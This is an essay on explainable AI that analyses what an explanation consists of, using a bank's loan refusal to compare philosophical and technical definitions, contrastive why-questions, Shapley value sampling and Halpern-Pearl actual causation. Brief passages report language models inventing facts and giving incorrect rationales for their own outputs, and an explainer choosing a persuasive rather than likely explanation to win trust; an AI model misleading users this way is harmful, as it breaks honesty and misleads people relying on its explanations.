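# What an explanation consists of in explainable AI: the phenomenon, its causes, the reasoning that links them, and who chooses the causes

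## An explainer, a user and the three parts of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An output might be a label on a photograph or a decision on a loan. Researchers did a good deal of this work in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Interest then slowed and later revived. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveys what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation. It attributes the revival to evidence that people were making little use of many AI applications, partly because of ethical concerns and partly because they did not trust them.

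Researchers in this field often think of explanation as an exchange between an explainer, who gives the explanation, and a user, who receives it. The explainer may be a person, the AI system itself or a separate program that inspects the system. The explanation has three parts: the phenomenon to be explained, the causes the explainer cites to account for it, and the link, which is the reasoning or relation by which those causes account for the phenomenon. Much of the literature calls the phenomenon the "explanandum" and whatever accounts for it the "explanans", and many authors call the user the "explainee" or "addressee". The five elements come from different writers, and none of the definitions compared below lists all of them.

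### Ana's loan

Suppose that a bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant has a missed payment and also has either a low income or high debt. As a formula:

refuse = missed payment AND (low income OR high debt)

Ana has all three, so the model refuses her. She asks why, and the bank writes back: "The model refused your application because you have a missed payment and a low income, and it refuses everyone who has both."

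The phenomenon here is the refusal of Ana's application. It is one decision about one person, and an account of how the bank lends in general would be an answer to some other question. The causes are the missed payment and the low income. The link is the last clause, about the model refusing everyone who has both. Without that clause Ana would have two facts about herself and one fact about the bank, and she would have to guess what connects them. (In everyday replies the link often shrinks to the word "because", and the user fills in the rest.)

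Everything in the bank's letter is true, but the letter leaves out Ana's high debt, which satisfies the bracket in the rule just as well as her low income does. If Ana reads the letter, earns more and applies again, she will get the same answer, because her debt will still satisfy the bracket. Reducing only her debt would not help either, because her income would still be low. If her record had no missed payment, the model would grant the loan whatever her income and debt.

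A program could have drafted the reply using one of two common kinds of method. A feature attribution gives each input of a model a number for its contribution to an output, so Ana might see a large number beside "missed payment" and smaller ones beside income and debt. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In Ana's case, the model would have granted the loan if she had not missed the payment. Both differ from the bank's letter. The attribution gives weighted candidate causes but leaves out the rule that connects them to the refusal, while the counterfactual shows that the refusal depended on the missed payment but not why. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how XAI methods produce explanations, treats outputs like these as candidate evidence. Someone still has to read them, select from them and give an explanation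 to the person who asked.

### Where the parts come from

The terms "explanandum" and "explanans" come from the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divided an explanation into these two parts. They took the words from the Latin *explanare* instead of using the more customary "explicandum" and "explicans" because they wanted to keep "explicans" for the analysis of meanings. They defined the explanandum as the sentence that describes the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. The explanans is the set of sentences offered to account for the phenomenon, some stating particular conditions and others stating general laws.

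In Ana's case the explanandum is the sentence "The model refused Ana's application." The particular conditions are her missed payment and her low income, and the nearest thing to a law is the statement that the model refuses everyone who has both. Hempel and Oppenheim would therefore place this general statement, which serves as the link in the bank's letter, inside the explanans. The explanandum must follow from the explanans by logical deduction, but they treat this as a condition for a sound explanation rather than one of its parts.

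Under their definition, whether a set of sentences explains another sentence also doesn't depend on who utters them or whether anyone understands them, only on the sentences themselves. XAI authors have kept the vocabulary but use it more loosely. Most now use "explanandum" for the phenomenon itself, or for the model, and few insist on general laws.

In *Explanation in Science* (2012), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy based on 781 articles from one year of the journal *Science*, Overton treats the link as a separate part of an explanation. The three parts are the explanans (what explains), the explanandum (what is explained) and the explain-relation between them. More exactly, some quality of the explanans explains some quality of the explanandum. Ana's record has the quality of containing a missed payment, which explains why the decision has the quality of being a refusal. The explain-relation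 must depend on another relation, which Overton calls the core relation. This is causation in some explanations and something else in others, such as the relation of a scientific model to what it models.

An explanation needs a link as its third component because the same cause and phenomenon can be connected in more than one way. Suppose the bank wrote its rule after studying past borrowers. The bank could then connect Ana's low income to her refusal through the rule, or through the fact that past borrowers on low incomes defaulted more often. Ana can use the first link to work out what the model would do with a different applicant, and the second to work out why the bank has such a rule and what might have made it choose another. Overton holds that every core relation has to support this kind of reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

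Overton derived the three-part account from published science and expected it to hold for informal conversation too, but did not test that, so applying it to a bank's letter goes beyond the evidence behind it. Miller cites a different work by Overton for a definition with only two parts: the explanans, which is the answer to a why-question, and the explanandum, which is what the person asking takes for granted. When Ana asks "Why did you refuse my loan?", the explanandum is the refusal.

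The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1986 that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. He described explaining as an act in which somebody who has such information tries to convey it to somebody else. Miller opens a chapter on what explanation is with that passage. In Miller's survey, which drew on more than 250 publications, an explainer accounts for its own or another agent's decisions to a person, called the explainee. Miller regards XAI as a problem of interaction between humans and machines and doubts that more AI alone will solve it.

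### Product and process

The word "explanation" can refer to a text, as in "The bank's explanation was two clauses long", or to an activity, as in "The bank's explanation took two weeks". Most papers on XAI use the word for both. Miller, following the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, accepts that explanation is both a process and a product, but argues that it involves two processes.

An explanation involves a cognitive process, a product and a social process. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out what caused the event by reasoning back from the outcome to the hypothesis that would best account for it (philosophers call this abduction), and selects some of the causes. The result is the product. In the social process, the explainer uses it to transfer knowledge to the explainee, normally so that the explainee has enough information to understand the causes. In Ana's case, the cognitive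 process is whatever the bank's staff or software did with her file and the rule to arrive at two causes. The product is the letter. The social process includes sending it, Ana's reading of it, and any question she asks next.

Miller uses the distinction to criticise much of the XAI literature. Extracting a chain of causes from a model and showing it to someone is what Miller calls causal attribution. It is not by itself an explanation, although the person might be able to build one from it. A bank that sent Ana its source code and her complete file would have given her all the relevant information. She could probably work out an explanation from it if the model were a one-line rule, but not if it were a neural network, and the argument is strongest for models of that size.

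Miller also says in the survey that finding the causes is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, because they are well understood and accessible in the underlying model. That is true of the bank's rule, but the evidence suggests it is not true of deep neural networks, where the cognitive process can fail long before anybody writes to Ana. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations without human subjects, notes that there is usually no known correct explanation to check a method's output against, because having one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

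*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) divides the vocabulary differently, reserving "explanation" for the process and using "explanans" for its output. It defines an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a human consumer understand something related to those facts. If only another machine consumes the output, the handbook calls the process verification rather than explanation. It also separates explanation from interpretation, which means assigning meaning to the output, for instance by agreeing that red on a heatmap stands for high values.

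Dembinsky and colleagues adopt this terminology. In their review, the explanandum is a model and its prediction. The explanation is an algorithm, which they liken to a mathematical function that takes the explanandum and returns the explanans, such as a heatmap over an image. Their use of the terms is weak evidence that the terms have spread, since Lucieri and Dengel co-wrote both papers. A reader who moves between these two papers and Miller's survey has to translate. Someone who calls an explanation faulty is criticizing the program in the Handbook's sense of the word, but the letter in ordinary usage.

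Still, the separation is useful, whatever we call it. Suppose an attribution program reports that Ana's postcode weighed heavily in her refusal. The model may use postcodes, contrary to what the bank believes, or the model may be fine and the attribution program wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people who see an unexpected output cannot confidently tell which has happened, and that a mistake either way can lead them to lose trust in a model that works or, worse, gain trust in one that does not.

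### Competing definitions

Palacio and colleagues collected nine definitions of "explanation" from earlier work, which differ on what kind of thing an explanation is. Two define it as a simpler model that approximates a complicated one, and another defines it as the assignment of causal responsibility. Yet another defines it as the features that contributed to a decision in a given case, which in Ana's example would be only the three items in her file. The Handbook warns that researchers with different definitions solve different problems and then cannot compare results. It likens this to research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. Researchers in that field worked without a shared definition of an attack, and many of the defences they proposed quickly proved ineffective.

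Bollaert and Coppin (2024), in *Vers l'XAI sémantique*, found that there was still no agreed definition of explanation after the Handbook. They adopted Lewis's causal definition and added that every explanation involves an explainee, an explainer, an explanandum and a context, including both parties' motives. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions from software engineering and proposed a fifth: an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. The person represents a target group. For a smart coffee machine, their running example, the groups might be consumers and maintenance workers.

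Leue and colleagues chose the verb "contributes" deliberately. One of the four earlier definitions, by Köhl and colleagues, requires information that makes any representative of the target group understand. By that standard, if the bank sent its letter to a thousand refused applicants and a single representative one still didn't understand, the letter would not be an explanation. Leue and colleagues follow a milder wording because they think a single piece of information is seldom enough for full understanding.

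The table sets five of the accounts against the five elements.

| Account | Explainer | User | Phenomenon | Causes | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | No | No | Yes, as a sentence | Yes, as statements of conditions | Partly: laws belong to the explanans, and deduction is a condition |
| Overton | No | No | Yes | Allowed; the explanans need not be a cause | Yes, as a component |
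| Miller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a selected few | Not as a separate part |
| Palacio and colleagues | Yes, in the surrounding discussion | Yes | Yes, as facts about the model | Allowed, not required | No |
| Leue and colleagues | Yes, in the surrounding discussion | Yes | Yes | Not required | No |

Only the phenomenon appears in every row. The two philosophical accounts specify the content of an explanation closely but leave out the people, while the two more recent technical accounts include the people but specify the content only loosely. As a result, some replies count as explanations under one account but not another. Suppose the bank had sent Ana a flawless deduction of her refusal in a logical notation she cannot read. Hempel and Oppenheim would accept it as an explanation, but Leue and colleagues would not, because it adds nothing to her understanding. If the bank had told her only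 that the model reads three items from each file, that may well have helped her understand the system a little, and so could count as an explanation for Leue and colleagues, even though it cites no cause of her refusal.

Researchers disagree about whether a definition of explanation should require causes. Palacio and colleagues say it should not, because some questions that deserve an explanation are not about causes, and they want a framework that covers every case. Miller grants that non-causal explanations exist, for instance of what somebody meant by a remark, but sets them aside. Bollaert and Coppin go further and hold that the disputed cases, such as explanations of mathematical axioms, do not come up in XAI. That seems too strong, since Ana might ask what the bank means by a low income, and a good answer would be a definition that mentions no cause. For her original question, the causal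 reading is the natural one. But a program that finds a statistical association has not necessarily found a cause, so Zhong sensibly says that an explanation includes reasons or causes "when those claims are warranted".

Keeping all five elements apart is useful because each can go wrong separately. The bank might explain its lending policy when Ana asked about her own case. It might cite a cause that played no part in the refusal, or cite true causes but leave her unable to see how they led to it. Or it might send her a letter better suited to an auditor.

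### More than one true answer

None of this determines which causes the bank should put in the letter. The bank could truthfully cite Ana's missed payment and low income, her missed payment and high debt, or all three. It could also cite only the missed payment, which is perhaps the most useful reply if she wants to know what kept her from getting the loan. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and the loan decision also has causes beyond them, such as the data the bank used to train the model and the choice to use a model at all.

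Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that there can always be several explanations and that the right one depends on what the explainee already knows. They recall a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. He said that a proper answer would depend on the interviewer's background, and that any answer could raise new questions. They also criticise most XAI methods of the time for providing information about a model's inner workings without considering who would receive it. Their own scale of explanation systems runs from level 0 to level 4, and knowledge of the explainee is included only from level 3.

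Miller observes that the explainer and the user may want different things. For example, a system's explanation may be meant to win trust, while the user wants to understand the decision. Miller adds that a less likely but more convincing explanation may then suit the explainer better. A bank might prefer to mention the missed payment, which is hard to dispute, and not say what income it counts as low. When many causes are true and a letter has room for only a few, someone has to decide which ones the user gets.

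## What exactly is being explained

The bank cannot choose causes for its letter until it knows what Ana wants explained. When she asked "Why did you refuse my loan?", she probably meant the model's output in her own case. But several other questions sound similar, and a good answer to one can be useless or even false as an answer to another.

### The output, the world and the model

Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020), in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, discuss an image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" and a user who asks why this is a cat. Between two people, the thing to explain would be that the picture shows a cat. Tuckey and colleagues argue that with an AI system it should be that the system classified the picture as one of a cat. People can normally assume that they share background knowledge with each other, but not with a classifier, so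 the user has reason to question how the system reached the label as well as what is in the picture. The difference is clearest when the label is wrong. If the photograph shows a fox, we can still explain why the system classified it as a cat, though not why it is one.

Ana's case divides in the same way. The output is the refusal, and its causes are in her file. The bank wants to know a fact in the world, whether she would repay. If she would not, the reason might be an insecure job or a sick parent, neither of which is an input to the model. Since she never gets the loan, nobody will find out whether she would have repaid it.

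*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) adds that a method may aim to explain the model's prediction, the real quantity that the model predicts, or some element inside the model. In the bank's rule, one such element is the bracket "low income OR high debt". Her income and debt explain why the bracket was true. Her missed payment was essential to the refusal but did not affect the bracket. In a neural network, the element might be a single neuron, whose activation Tuckey and colleagues explain by citing the neurons in the previous layer.

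Freiesleben and König make a similar distinction among the causes, between the model's inputs and the real quantities behind them. If a clerk had mistyped Ana's income, the figure in her file would help explain the refusal, but her actual income would not.

The phenomenon can also be the model's behaviour in general. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that an explanation of one decision covers only the segment of the model relevant to that decision. For example, a program that tests Ana's inputs one at a time will find that changing her debt alone makes no difference. This finding is true of Ana but badly wrong as a description of the model, because the decision depends entirely on debt for an applicant with a missed payment and a good income.

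Confusing the model with the world is probably the most harmful of these mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that XAI methods by default explain the model, although people often read the results as explanations of the world. One of its examples is a model that predicts loan defaults. Age might be unrelated to default, but the model might still use it to remove age-related differences from other inputs that do predict default. An attribution that gave age a large number would then describe the model correctly, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude from it that age affects repayment.

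Some users do want to know about the world. *Sibyl* (2021), a case study of screeners who used a model to help judge risk, separates an explanation's accuracy (how well it predicts what happens) from its fidelity (how well it describes the model). It reports that the screeners mostly wanted accurate information about the case at hand. Part of the evidence is that they asked for "risk and protective factors" instead of "negative and positive features", but they may only have disliked the jargon.

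### Why this and not that

Even if Ana and the bank agree that her question is about the output, it is still incomplete. Miller reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur, so that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q, which Miller calls the foil.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this idea part of a theory of explanation in 1980. One of his examples is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the same wording and the same event, it might mean "Why was it Adam who ate it?", "Why the apple and not some other fruit?", or "Why did he eat it instead of handing it back to Eve?" "He was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the last question, but not to the one about other fruit.

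On van Fraassen's analysis, three things together determine a why-question:

- the topic, which is the proposition that the questioner takes to be true and wants a reason for;
- the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic;
- the relevance relation, which settles what sort of reason the questioner is asking for.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the required way. If the question has a false presupposition, it has no answer, and the right response is to correct the presupposition. For example, if Ana asked why the bank had refused her and not her neighbour, when it had refused them both, the right response would be to tell her that her neighbour was also refused.

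Suppose first that Ana is asking why she was refused instead of approved. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) formally defines a contrastive explanation, which fits this question, as a minimal set of input values such that, once we set them aside, the remaining values no longer guarantee the prediction. Ana's missed payment is an answer on its own, because her low income and high debt do not guarantee a refusal without it. Her low income is not, because the missed payment and the debt still guarantee the refusal. The only other answer is her low income and high debt together. The bank's letter cited the missed payment and the low income, which were enough to get her refused but are not a contrastive explanation. She may have wanted to know what would have had to be different for her to be approved.

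If the applicant is asking why she was refused instead of offered a smaller loan, nothing in her file explains it. The rule doesn't consider the loan amount and can only approve or refuse. The explanation is that the bank built the model this way, and no method that searches the model's inputs will find that.

Or Ana may be asking why the bank refused her when it approved her neighbour. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a different type of question. A foil is an alternative outcome in the same situation, but here Ana is comparing two situations, and Miller calls the outcome in the other one a surrogate. Suppose the neighbour also has a missed payment, but a good income and little debt. The missed payment was the best short answer to why Ana was not approved, but it can't explain why the bank treated them differently, because they both have one. Her low income and high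 debt can. If the neighbour's file were identical to hers, nothing in the model could explain the difference, and Ana might reasonably suspect that somebody at the bank had overruled it.

Which of these she means depends on what she expected, and she and the bank may have to settle it between them.

The relevance relation also matters, even when the contrast is fixed. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is an impudent answer if the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors, but a sensible one if they are rewiring the house. Similarly, "because you missed a payment" and "because the bank wants fewer defaults" may both be true of Ana's refusal.

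Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that theories like van Fraassen's leave explanation without any objectivity. The objection has some merit, because van Fraassen's relevance relation can in principle admit spells cast by witches, and he leaves judging the quality of the answer to a later stage. But he also holds that context selects only among scientifically relevant factors. Ana's interests can determine whether the bank should mention her income or her missed payment, but they can't make her star sign a cause.

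Páez also distinguishes two questions that XAI researchers often conflate. The answer to "Why P rather than Q?" is a fact, such as that Ana missed a payment. The answer to "What would have brought about Q?" is a hypothetical statement, such as that she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment. Páez calls only the factual answer an explanation, although many papers use "contrastive explanation" for the hypothetical one. It is easy to derive one answer from the other in Ana's case, but not in the case of the smaller loan, because no change to her file would have produced that offer.

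### A dispute about sampling

Freiesleben and König argue that confusion in XAI often arises because it is unclear what a method is meant to explain. They think that disputes over how to sample inputs, which look purely technical, are often about which phenomenon to explain. The longest-running such dispute concerns Shapley values, a popular basis for feature attributions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In XAI the players are the model's inputs. A program starts from the model's average output, reveals one person's inputs one at a time in some order, and records how much the expected output changes each time. It then averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. The difficulty is that at each step the program must compute the expected output from only some of the inputs, so it has to fill in the rest.

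Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this. The observational way fills in the missing inputs from people who resemble the applicant on the known ones. The interventional way ignores the resemblance and draws the missing inputs from everybody. (Many papers call the resulting values conditional and marginal.)

A small example shows how much the results can differ. It uses a simpler model that refuses everyone with a low income and nobody else. The file also contains a postcode, which the model ignores. Half of all applicants have low incomes, but 80% of those who share Ana's postcode do. The table shows the expected chance of refusal as the program reveals her inputs.

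| Known inputs | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With observational sampling, revealing the postcode first raises the expected value by 0.3, and revealing it second adds nothing, so the postcode gets the average, 0.15. Income adds 0.5 when revealed first and 0.2 when revealed second, so it gets 0.35. With interventional sampling, the postcode gets 0 and income gets all 0.5. So when an attribution gives weight to Ana's postcode, the model may not use postcodes at all, and the program may be correctly measuring what her postcode indicates about the likely output.

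Chen and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. The observational method still assigned it some credit because it correlates with the inputs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on whether the user wants attributions that are true to the model or true to the data, whereas other researchers had argued that one method was better in general. Chen and colleagues use bank lending as an example of when attributions should be true to the model. They trained a model to predict default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value under each method and set up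 to ten of them, in order, to the average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

The interventional ranking was almost certain to do better in this comparison. In a linear model, an input's interventional value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when we set that input to the average. The result still illustrates why a refused applicant should prefer this ranking, because changing an input that the model ignores would not change the score.

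Their example of when to explain the data rather than the model comes from cancer research. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. A biologist wants to know which genes are worth testing, not which ones the model happened to pick.

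This supports Freiesleben and König's diagnosis. The applicant is asking about the output and the biologist about the world, so the two methods don't compete. But I don't think this difference explains the whole dispute, and their own paper suggests why.

Interventional sampling produces people who could hardly exist, such as an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. Freiesleben and König note that models behave unreliably on inputs unlike any in their training data, and that two models that fit the same data equally well can disagree there. They accept that such inputs reveal something about the model, which may help with debugging, but they think that for most purposes people want to know how the model behaves on inputs it is supposed to handle well. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for observational values, also objects to implausible combinations of inputs.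 So two people can agree that they are explaining the model but disagree about which inputs to test it on.

Researchers have not settled on one version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the observational version as standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it computes, which would at least let readers know what the numbers describe.

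### One word, one answer or a habit

With a language model there are more phenomena to choose from, because the output is text. Suppose the bank uses one to write its letters. Ana might ask why it wrote "declined" and not "refused". The phenomenon is then one word, and the foils are the other words the model could have written in its place. She might also ask about the whole answer, such as why the letter gives her income as the reason and not her debt. Or an auditor who has read a thousand letters might ask why the model keeps citing income thresholds that the bank does not have.

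The auditor is asking about a recurring behaviour, usually called hallucination. Afroogh and colleagues attribute it to training and evaluation that reward confident guesses over expressions of uncertainty. This may explain why language models make things up in general, but it does not explain why Ana's letter gives a threshold of 30,000 instead of 25,000. To explain that, somebody would have to examine the letter itself and the information available to the model.

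Afroogh and colleagues also discuss a study in which researchers used BERT, an older language model, to assign neuroradiology protocols, and an attribution method to highlight the individual words that mattered to its choices. Removing those words made the model perform much worse. But expert reviewers found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts and picked out generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlights frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning, but the evidence they describe fits at least as well with the possibility that the highlights were accurate and the model was relying on the wrong words. The reviewers judged the highlights by whether they gave the medical reasons for a protocol, although the method was meant to explain the model's output.

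The ambiguity in "Why is this a cat?" also arises when a user asks a language model to explain its own answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave an incorrect rationale for a correct label on the reliability of news. Those rationales were wrong about the news, but checking the news cannot show whether they were also wrong about what led the model to the label.

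### Explaining a decision or understanding a model

Páez thinks XAI should aim at understanding, and that a user cannot understand a single decision without some understanding of the model behind it. Páez's example is a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but knows nothing else about it. This person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because they cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted. Answering such questions takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works.

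Ana is in much the same position after reading the bank's letter. She knows two causes of the refusal, but she cannot tell what would happen if she earned more, and she would probably guess wrong. Trying different inputs would help, but Páez thinks the generalisations people form this way are weakly supported and that real what-if reasoning depends on knowing how the model works.

Páez also argues that nobody can give a true explanation, as philosophers have traditionally required, for the decisions of an opaque model such as a deep neural network. Understanding is less demanding. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better because it distorts distances and the positions of tunnels. A simplified model that approximates the opaque one could help in the same way if it is faithful enough and its users know its limits.

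Several philosophers, by contrast, hold that understanding is built from explanations. Páez quotes Wesley Salmon, who says that understanding results from our ability to construct scientific explanations, and Michael Strevens, who says that explanation is essential to scientific understanding. Kareem Khalifa goes furthest, claiming that a theory of how we know explanations can capture everything philosophically important about scientific understanding. On this view, Ana's trouble is that the bank gave her a poor explanation. If it had sent her the whole rule, she could have answered every what-if question about it, and the rule and her file together are an explanation by any standard.

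This reply seems right for a model as simple as the bank's. Páez deliberately considers only black boxes, where the argument is stronger. Even for black boxes, the claim that a true explanation is impossible in principle seems too strong. Páez bases it partly on the randomness used in training, but that randomness does not prevent a true account of what the finished network computes for one applicant. The harder problem is that such an account might be far too long for anyone to follow.

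Researchers also disagree about how much XAI should rely on simplified models. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to scientific models and conclude that XAI should put more effort into other kinds of explanation, because an approximation may mislead a lay user who doesn't know where it fails. Páez accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Evidence on what users understand could help resolve this, but Páez found little. In one experiment on credit scoring, 51 graduate business students answered questions more accurately, faster and more confidently with a type of decision table than with decision trees or written rules. Páez considers the study of limited use because the formats were extremely simple and all the participants were business students.

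## What counts as a cause

Suppose Ana and the bank agree that she is asking why the model refused her instead of approving her. The obvious causes are in her file, but many other things also contributed to the refusal, and some of them would be good answers to a slightly different question.

### Where the causes might lie

The values in Ana's file can explain why the model refused her and approved someone else, because those values vary between applicants. To explain why a low income counts against an applicant at all, we need the training data, which here is the bank's records of past borrowers. But every decision the model makes depends on those same records, including approvals, so they don't explain why it refused Ana in particular.

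The training procedure is a separate cause from the data. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* that regularization, a common technique that penalises complicated models, can shrink the influence of an input that really affects the outcome, or drop the input entirely. Perhaps Ana has held the same job for twenty years, which makes her a safer borrower than her file suggests. If the model ignores job history, the training procedure may be why.

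Decisions by the people who built the system also contributed. Somebody at the bank decided how late a payment has to be before it counts as missed. If Ana paid three days late, the model would have approved her had the bank allowed a week. That decision is as much a cause of the refusal as the late payment is, though it can't explain why the bank treated her differently from an applicant who paid on time.

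The internal components of the model, such as the bracket in the bank's rule or the neurons in a network, may also count as causes. They can explain how the inputs led to the refusal, but not where the inputs came from or why the model has those components. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) draws on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between etiological explanations, which reveal some of the causes that led up to an event, and constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism underlying it. An account of the bank's training data would be etiological, and an account of the bracket would be constitutive.

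### Structural causal models and interventions

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. The cause in the second kind of claim is called an actual cause, and this is what Ana wants. Even if high debt generally leads the model to refuse people, it may have had nothing to do with her refusal.

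The usual tool for such questions is a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from those of other variables. Halpern considers only models without feedback, so once we know the exogenous values, we can work out the rest in order. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, for cases where nobody knows their values.

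For Ana, the main equation is the bank's rule:

refused = missed payment AND (low income OR high debt)

The three variables on the right are also endogenous, but their equations are trivial. Each one copies whatever Ana's circumstances put into her file.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. We replace the variable's equation with a constant, leave all the other equations alone and recalculate. To intervene on Ana's income, we would write "low income = false" and see what the rule returns. This is different from looking up applicants with good incomes and seeing how they fared, because those people probably differ from Ana in other ways, including their debts. (The interventional and observational Shapley values differ along the same lines.)

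### The but-for test and its trouble with Ana's income

Lawyers have a simple test for an actual cause. An event passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have happened without it.

Ana's missed payment passes the test, since the model would have approved her without it. Her low income and high debt both fail, because either one satisfies the bracket without the other. So the test finds only one cause, and half of the bank's letter seems irrelevant.

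That can't be right, because the model would have approved Ana if she had had neither a low income nor high debt. Something must therefore have satisfied the condition in brackets. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an outcome has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough on its own.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a way round the problem in 2001. They apply the but-for test after supposing a change to the situation, which they call a contingency. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) gives the example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest down. If we suppose the second match was not lit, the fire depends on the first. Likewise, if we suppose Ana had no debt, the refusal depends on her income, so her low income counts as a cause. If we suppose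 her income was good, her debt counts as a cause too.

Under their definition, the cause and the outcome must both have happened, the but-for test must hold under some permitted contingency, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Without the last condition, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette did.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which contingencies to permit. Halpern and Pearl revised the second condition in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl described a case in which one man shoots a prisoner and another man has a loaded gun but doesn't fire it. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the prisoner's death.

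The same problem arises with the bank's rule. Consider an applicant with no missed payment, a good income and high debt. The model approves her because of her clean record. Her good income contributes nothing, because her high debt satisfies the bracketed condition whatever she earns. But if she had missed a payment and had little debt, her approval would depend on her income, so under the 2001 definition her good income is a cause of the approval. The 2005 version also requires that a cause still be enough for the outcome if we make only some of those changes. If we add the missed payment but leave her debt high, the model refuses her despite her good income, so her income no longer counts as a cause.

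Halpern's 2015 version is stricter and simpler. It lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Ana's debt is high, so we can't assume she has no debt. Her low income alone is therefore not a cause, but her low income and high debt together are a cause, and each is part of that joint cause.

| Test | Missed payment | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
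| 2001 and 2005 definitions | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| 2015 definition | Cause | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |

Halpern has also proposed a measure of responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies it to a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist start at the same time. Under the 2015 definition, responsibility is one divided by the sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number we have to hold fixed to show that it is a cause. The lightning and the arsonist each have a responsibility of 1/2. By the same formula, Ana's missed payment has a responsibility of 1, and her income and her debt each have a responsibility of 1/2.

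Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. He sees it as an advantage of the 2015 version that it distinguishes cases where either factor is enough from cases where both are necessary. This would be useful to Ana, because if a letter described her income and debt as a joint cause, she would know that both have to change. But people ordinarily call each factor a cause, and Halpern concedes that what we call causes in everyday language are often only parts of causes under his definition. Harding and colleagues build their theory on this broader everyday view, and need only an account that treats each factor as a cause. Under any of the three definitions, the bank was entitled to mention Ana's low income.

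### Two programs with the same outputs

Actual causes can also depend on how a program reaches its output. Halpern discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw was obviously the cause, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have shattered without it. This is called preemption. Halpern and Pearl handle it by adding variables for the intermediate events, in this case whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

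Suppose the bank's program checks income first, and checks debt only if the income is good. Ana's low income is enough for a refusal, so the debt check never runs. If her income were good and the debt check still didn't run, nothing would trigger a refusal. By the reasoning in Halpern's example, her low income is now a cause in its own right, and her high debt isn't even part of one.

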